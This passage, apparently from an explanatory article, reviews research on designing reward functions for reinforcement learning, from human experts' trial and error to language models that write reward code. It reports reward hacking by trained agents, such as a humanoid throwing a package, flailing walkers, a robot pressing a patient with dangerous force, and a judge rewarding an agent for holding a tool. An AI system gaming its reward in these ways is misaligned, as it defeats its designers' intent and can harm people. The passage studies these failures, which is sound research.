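Trial and error can also fit the reward too closely to the algorithm the designer uses. To measure this, Booth and colleagues built reward functions from nine values for each of the four numbers. They dropped those that obviously didn't match the task, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns, and ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did on the task metric during training. Then they changed one setting and repeated the ranking.

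They compared rankings with Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changed | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
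| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |

A value of 0.07 means the two rankings agreed on only about 53.5% of pairs. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so some disagreement is natural. The learning rate affects only how the agent learns, yet the correlation was hardly higher.

For more demanding algorithms, they tested 107 reward functions that the experts had tried. PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, agreed most, with a tau of 0.25. Tau for the other five pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13.

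Chance probably lowers these correlations, since each score averages only ten runs. It also exaggerates the most striking cases. With one reward function, the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million training steps, while A2C averaged 107. When the researchers repeated the test with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap.

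Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had abandoned a reward function that did better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. Under DDQN, one participant's earlier reward function gave about 28 steps without hunger per attempt, averaged over training, while the final one gave 0.2. But the threshold for "better" was only four steps per 200-step attempt, and each expert had tried about four reward functions, so some of the 15 cases may be due to chance.

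These results come from one toy task, and most of the participants were students who had an hour to work on it. They also had an exact task metric, which designers often lack. Every available algorithm could learn directly from that metric, yet 97% of the participants added intermediate rewards, which they might have needed in a harder task. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting of the algorithm, so that tuning the setting can't change the task definition.

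### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Knox and colleagues found the same habits in published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail, often by writing to the authors. All eight author groups who described their design process used trial and error, typically by adjusting the weights of the terms summed in the reward until the car drove well enough.

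Only one of the ten publications fully specified its task, including the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an attempt. These details can change the effect of a reward. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, the penalty for a crash one minute ahead is discounted to about 0.2% of its full value.

The researchers propose eight sanity checks, several of which need no training at all. One is to take two attempts that everybody would rank the same way and calculate their returns. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 for leaving the lane and, by their account, at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a route of 1 km, the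 returns are

- crash: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
- parked: 0

The penalty for wrecking the car is equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crash a higher reward, although one of those was for a racing game.

A reward can pass this check and still accept far too much risk, so another check asks how often the car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. One reward function for crossing an intersection gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying parked until time runs out. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when

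0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successes per crash. A crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine would accept a crash about every kilometre, some 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US. These figures depend on assumed speeds and distances, but no reasonable change in the assumptions would close a gap that large.

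Early in training, a harsh penalty for crashing might teach a driving policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer should also check whether the algorithm changes the rewards. If the software clips them to between −1 and 1, a penalty of a million for a crash becomes a penalty of 1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

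A third check is for terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome. Thirteen of the 19 publications had them. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. None of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail separated these terms from the true reward or had a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. If the two are separate, the designer can plot both during training and see whether the shaping terms are still helping.

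Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The designer may tune separate shaping terms, because they are part of the solution rather than the task. The designer may also revise the true reward if the policy's behaviour reveals something new about what the task requires.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* starts from the assumption that designers make mistakes. Its authors treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and as strong evidence only for the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

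probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

where β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula to work backwards from the written reward to the true rewards that could plausibly lie behind it.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains no lava, so the designer never thinks about it. Suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 as possible true rewards for lava. All three would lead to the same behaviour on the training map, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer one over another. The robot then plans for the worst case, −10, and goes around the lava.

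In simulation, robots that used this method drove into lava less often than robots that optimised the reward as written, even when the designer had provided no way to recognise lava. Avoiding lava was much harder when the reward depended on a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and targets, because it could mislabel lava as a target.

The experts' results partly support the assumption. Their rewards were far more reliable in easy layouts than in hard ones, so it makes sense to trust a reward less in situations unlike those the designer tested. But 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layouts. The method also uses a simple model of the designer's errors, whereas Booth and colleagues found that many experts make the same mistake of rating single states.

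Planning for the worst case has a drawback, since the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The method also has to work out the best behaviour for many possible rewards, which is slow even in a small grid. For a large language model, that could mean a training run for each reward.

### Scoring a reward against an expert's choices

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) turns the comparison of a crash with a parked car into a score. A domain expert picks the better attempt in each of several pairs, and a program checks whether the reward function gives that attempt the higher return. The score is Kendall's tau again. Without ties, it is

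(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

A reward function that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. The calculation takes moments because it doesn't require training a policy.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had 11 people choose between ready-made rewards for the hungry and thirsty creature, and the TAC score raised their rate of choosing a successful one by 41%. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All 11 could watch 15 pairs of clips, see which clip the expert preferred and read both returns. Six also saw the TAC score after every change to the weights.

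| | Without TAC | With TAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landings on the pad after training | 20% | 63% |
| Average number of weight changes | 50 | 44 |

The people with the score also reported about a 30% lower workload. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups had only five and six people (the standard errors of the landing rates are 20 and 18 percentage points). Still, the two groups had nearly the same information, so a single summary number seems to have been useful.

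Designing a reward was still hard with the score. The assisted group's rewards led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 100% for the simulation's standard reward. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a program learn the weights from 148 of the expert's choices. The learned rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time with a training objective based on TAC and 50% with the usual Bradley–Terry method, but this difference could be due to chance.

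TAC helps with weights, but someone must already have chosen the right terms. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) addresses that earlier step by having two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what people might want and which of those objectives the environment's data can measure. TAC also covers only the attempts in its pairs, so a reward could agree with the expert on all 15 pairs and still give its highest return to a behaviour nobody has filmed.

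### People without training

Beginners might struggle to write rewards even more than experts do, and might find it easier to state a goal. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course. They watched a simulated robot or car complete a task, then described the task both as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they gave points to combinations of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase.

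| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main study, 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlighted changing facts, 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts only, 15 people | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, many participants included intermediate steps in the goal. They ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible. A reward can give points for such steps without requiring them to stay true. Once the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, the difference largely disappeared.

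The participants still preferred goals. Writing a reward took them an average of 149 seconds, compared with 82 for a goal, and 87% found goals easier.

This doesn't mean beginners design rewards as well as experts. The tasks had only six or seven facts and no randomness. The agents also couldn't get stuck in loops, so nobody could make the mistake that left the hungry creature at the water. Even so, more than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong.

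### How much carries over to language and vision

The best direct evidence from language models concerns rewards that suit only one learner. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models to diagram business processes, using 48 combinations of reward weights and other settings. Settings that worked for one model family didn't reliably work for the other, and equal weights were the safest default. This fits Booth and colleagues' results, as does the earlier finding that random rewards helped a Qwen model far more than Llama models.

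Comparing two outputs before training should also work for text and images, because it needs only the reward function and a pair of examples in which one is clearly better. If correctness is worth 0.5 and easy extras such as tags and brevity are worth 0.5 in total, the comparison shows that a wrong answer with every extra ties with a correct answer that has none. The edited medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* served as a similar test. For programming tasks, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) likewise advises designers to verify that a proxy tracks real success.

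The check on risk needs more care under GRPO, which normalizes rewards within each group of rollouts. If three of four rollouts earn the same reward and the fourth fails disastrously, the failure gets an advantage of −1.73 whether its penalty is 10 points or 10 million. To make rare disasters count for more, a designer has to change the normalization or the sampling as well as the penalty.

It is less clear whether designers of language rewards also rate single moments. Most language models get one reward for a finished answer, so they can't collect points by waiting. The problem can return when an agent gets a reward at every step, as with the judge that kept rewarding an agent for holding a tool. Experts who weight the criteria in a rubric may make a related mistake, since they judge each item separately although the policy maximises the sum. This point about rubrics is only inferred from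 the driving and grid-world results. None of these studies covered people writing rubrics or choosing rewards for an image generator, so the 53% failure rate can't be used as an estimate for those tasks.

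## Language models that write reward code

Much of the trial and error in reward design is programming, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly handed this work to language models. It suits simulated robots because the simulator stores every position, speed and contact as a variable, and a short program can combine these into a reward. (No variable holds the faithfulness of a summary, so this research has concentrated on robots and simple games.)

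*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the automated process into five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the environment's source code, and writes one or more reward functions in Python. It doesn't see any reward that came with the environment.
2. Software checks each program for errors.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward that passes.
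4. A task metric, a judge model or a person rates the trained policies.
5. The method keeps one or more of the rewards and gives the language model feedback on them, and the model writes the next batch.

### Eureka and Text2Reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write 16 reward functions per round for five rounds. The generated code often crashes, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 functions ran. After each round, Eureka keeps the reward function whose policy did best on the task metric. It then gives GPT-4 a record of how the metric and each term of that reward changed during training. If one term stayed constant, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it.

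*Bird's-Eye View* shows one round of Eureka in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model writes eight rewards, which all pass the checks, and Eureka trains a policy with each for a million steps. The best policy succeeds 89% of the time and the worst never does. Eureka keeps the best reward, reports how its terms for reaching, pressing and centring changed, and asks the model for a revision. The model wrote all eight rewards from the same prompt before receiving this feedback, so writing several rewards and testing them all can help a great deal even without feedback.

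Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 tasks (83%), with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The training settings favoured the human rewards because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings for those rewards. Combined with a curriculum of easier tasks, Eureka also trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen.

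The programs aren't always sensible, even when they work. In an example that Ma and colleagues print, a hand has to rotate an object. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so it paid the hand for moving its fingers away. The revision corrected this and added a penalty for rotating too fast, which applies at speeds above 0.5:

penalty = 0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

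This penalty shrinks as the speed rises, from 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.001 at 1.5, so the program barely penalizes very fast rotation. Eureka selects programs by their results, so a mistaken term can remain if the policy does well anyway.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) can take the feedback from a person. GPT-4 writes the reward code from an instruction and a compact description of the environment, which an expert has written as Python classes. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better. The researchers judged six new movements, including a backflip, successful in 94% to 100% of attempts.

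The user watches a video of the trained policy and types a comment. An instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up, and the robot lay down the wrong way up. A comment about the torso fixed this in the next version. For stacking cubes, two rounds of comments raised the success rate of one reward from zero to nearly 100%, but comments helped less when the first program was poor. The researchers acted as the users, looking only at videos and learning curves.

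### The Reward Design Agent

Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, and very different behaviours can produce the same numbers. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that should walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package instead, and this counted as a success because the check tested only whether the package had reached the target.

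The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks, seven in this case, and write a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 reviews videos of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the scores. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code. The policies train on the reward code rather than on GPT-5's scores, whereas some other methods use a vision-language model's scores directly as the reward.

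In one round, the humanoid leaned against the box and pushed it with its torso. GPT-5 gave it 0.5 for placing both hands on the box, then rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both. The new code multiplied the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 1 and the right hand's is 0, moving the box earns nothing, whereas multiplying by their average would still give half the reward.

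The package reached the target every time after an early round, when RDA's alignment score was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Alignment here is GPT-4.1's rating of how well a video follows the instruction. These are the averages for 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks:

| Source of the reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
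| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka succeeds more often on some tasks, and present alignment as their main contribution. Most of the improvement in alignment comes from analyzing videos. On two test tasks, adding video analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, while adding subtasks as well raised it only to 0.84. One OpenAI model guided the search and another graded the results, and no people rated the videos. The two models may make the same mistakes, though the difference between a push and a throw is easy to see.

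*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses video feedback for movements that are easier to recognize than to code. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, but a robot dog can earn a reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs. ROOT records every reward it tries, with a critique of the resulting video, and can return to an earlier reward when a revision makes things worse. People preferred its policies in 51% to 63% of comparisons on three movements, a negligible to moderate advantage.

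In the same study, a panel of vision-language models rated a competing method's trot 3.9 out of 5, but the trot scored 0% on a measure computed from simulator data, including foot contacts.

### Repairing rewards for sparse tasks

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026, since revised) treats a bad reward as a bug to diagnose. Its main tests use small grid worlds such as DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

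Two failures were common. In reward flooding, small bonuses add up to more than the reward for the task. One program gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so a hundred steps earned 2 points, while reaching the goal in these environments earns at most 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. In the other failure, the language model writes code that doesn't match the environment, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

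Their method trains a policy for 500 episodes and applies simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the next prompt warns of reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then revises the code. These are the success rates after full training:

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
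| Sparse reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One generated program | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using only the numbers | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Best of three separate programs | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised using the numbers and a list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with the full diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by hand | 100.0% | 29.2% |

Retrying with only the numbers was not enough. A general list of common failures gave much of the improvement, and the extra gain from diagnosing the specific failure could be due to chance.

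In a stricter test, the language model received the same list of known mistakes and a complete description of the environment before its first attempt. Revision then made no statistically clear difference in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, reached 84.2% on KeyCorridor on its first attempt and 99.9% after revision. A designer should therefore describe the environment fully and list the known mistakes at the start, which may reduce the number of repairs needed.

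The diagnosis can also do harm. The simulated running and hopping tasks have no success signal, so the software recorded a success rate of zero even when average rewards were around 2,000. The rule therefore flagged reward hacking every time, and the language model removed useful terms. On the hopping task, this process reached a return of 525, while training with the environment's ordinary reward reached 882 with the same total number of episodes.

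### Six methods under the same conditions

Each new method usually comes with its own language model, training budget and tasks, which makes the published results hard to compare. The Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which the *Bird's-Eye View* researchers released in October 2026, runs the methods in shared software. They compared six on 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards:

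| Method | How it searches |
| --- | --- |
| Eureka | Revises the best reward of the last round |
| REvolve | Keeps several separate groups of rewards, and changes or combines their members |
| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and adjusts their weights |
| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of revisions and can return to earlier branches |
| CARD | Writes one reward at a time and can screen it on past attempts before training |
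| RDA | Revises the reward whose policy looked best to the judge |

Every method except CARD wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies. The tasks came from Meta-World (a robot arm at a table), MuJoCo (simple bodies that run, hop or swim), Assistax (a robot arm that assists a patient) and HumanoidBench. REvolve did best overall, falling behind RDA only on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD used about a tenth of the training and did worse, but not by as much as that difference would suggest.

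The researchers then tested 30 design choices, switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- Evaluating the saved copy of the policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final copy.
- Summarizing the feedback for the language model.
- Ranking rewards by task success.
- Showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

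Two of Eureka's central ideas, putting the environment's source code in the prompt and reporting on each term of the reward, were among the 26 that showed no clear benefit. Adding RDA's subtasks to the prompt also showed no clear benefit. These ideas may have mattered more for weaker models such as the GPT-4 of 2023, and tests on nine tasks could have missed a small benefit.

More rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because later revisions mostly adjust weights. When Eureka wrote 16 rewards in total, writing them all at once worked about as well as writing them over several rounds on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. Writing them all at once did worst on three of the harder tasks, so feedback seems to help when a task isn't already easy.

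The search also doesn't rediscover the reward that human experts wrote. The researchers measured the distance between the generated and human rewards with a method that ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the generated rewards started fairly close to the human ones, at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. They came no closer over five rounds, and the closer ones didn't lead to better policies.

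#### The simple recipes that won

The researchers next built their own method by changing RDA step by step, testing 24 versions on four Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, makes five additions:

- The language model writes down its idea for the reward before the code.
- The method evaluates the saved policy with the highest return under its own reward.
- The judge gives a continuous score, twice.
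- The judge sees data from the simulator as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

ERA-S is identical to ERA-U except that it ranks rewards by the benchmark's own signal instead of the judge's score. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and again when the researchers left out the tasks used in development.

It is unclear which of the five additions made the recipes succeed, and only one of them is among the four choices that clearly helped on their own. The last step of development raised the lead over RDA from 0.01 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it both added the saved-policy rule and roughly tripled the amount of training. Both recipes, like RDA, start each new policy from the best one so far, while the other methods start from scratch. Part of their lead over those methods may therefore come from training the policy for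 longer rather than from better rewards, although starting from the best policy showed no clear benefit when tested separately.

### What two people saw in the videos

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies. They didn't know which method had produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

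| Benchmark | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations probably have different causes. On Assistax, people's judgments were more generous than the benchmark's scores because the camera often couldn't show whether a tool was touching the patient. On HumanoidBench, their judgments were stricter because the benchmark rewards upright forward motion that they didn't consider walking. A low correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether the people's judgments or the benchmark's scores were wrong.

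On the two HumanoidBench tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. All nine flailed their limbs, and the raters judged them unnatural. The study's simple hopping and rocking scripts earned about as much, so the problem is in the benchmark's reward.

One Assistax policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

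The raters agreed more about completion (a correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). The samples were small, at 24 and 17 clips, and both raters knew the tasks well. But naturalness isn't always a matter of taste. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one.

Claude Opus 5 also judged the clips. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human judges. A search that relies on such a judge gets its least reliable ratings when choosing among good policies.

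### Deciding what success means

Automation removes much of the labour of coding and tuning. In the study by Booth and colleagues, each expert tried about four reward functions in an hour, whereas a typical BIRD search tries 40 unattended. But the search takes computing power: one on HumanoidBench ran for about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, point out that Eureka can't define its own measure of good performance. In their system, LEARN-Opt, language models derive metrics from a written description of the robot and its task, then use them to rank the reward functions. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average reward function it generated failed, so the system needs several runs to find a good one.

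With LEARN-Opt, the designer doesn't have to write a metric, but the description matters more. If the description only requires the package to reach the target, the language model may write a metric that counts a throw as a success. If it specifies a gentle push, the model is more likely to measure speed and contact.

Someone also has to check what the judge can see. While preparing the BIRD study, the researchers found that a vision-language model had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. They noticed this only by watching the clips, which they then rendered again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions.

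Once a designer has noticed a problem, fixing the code can be easy. Assistax already records contact force, so a program could withhold the reward for scratching whenever the force exceeds a limit. The designer has to know that the task needs a limit, but can take the number from an international standard for collaborative robots, which lists limits for contact with different parts of the body. DrEureka, an extension of Eureka, prompts the language model from the start to write rewards for stable and smooth motion, which may prevent some of these problems.
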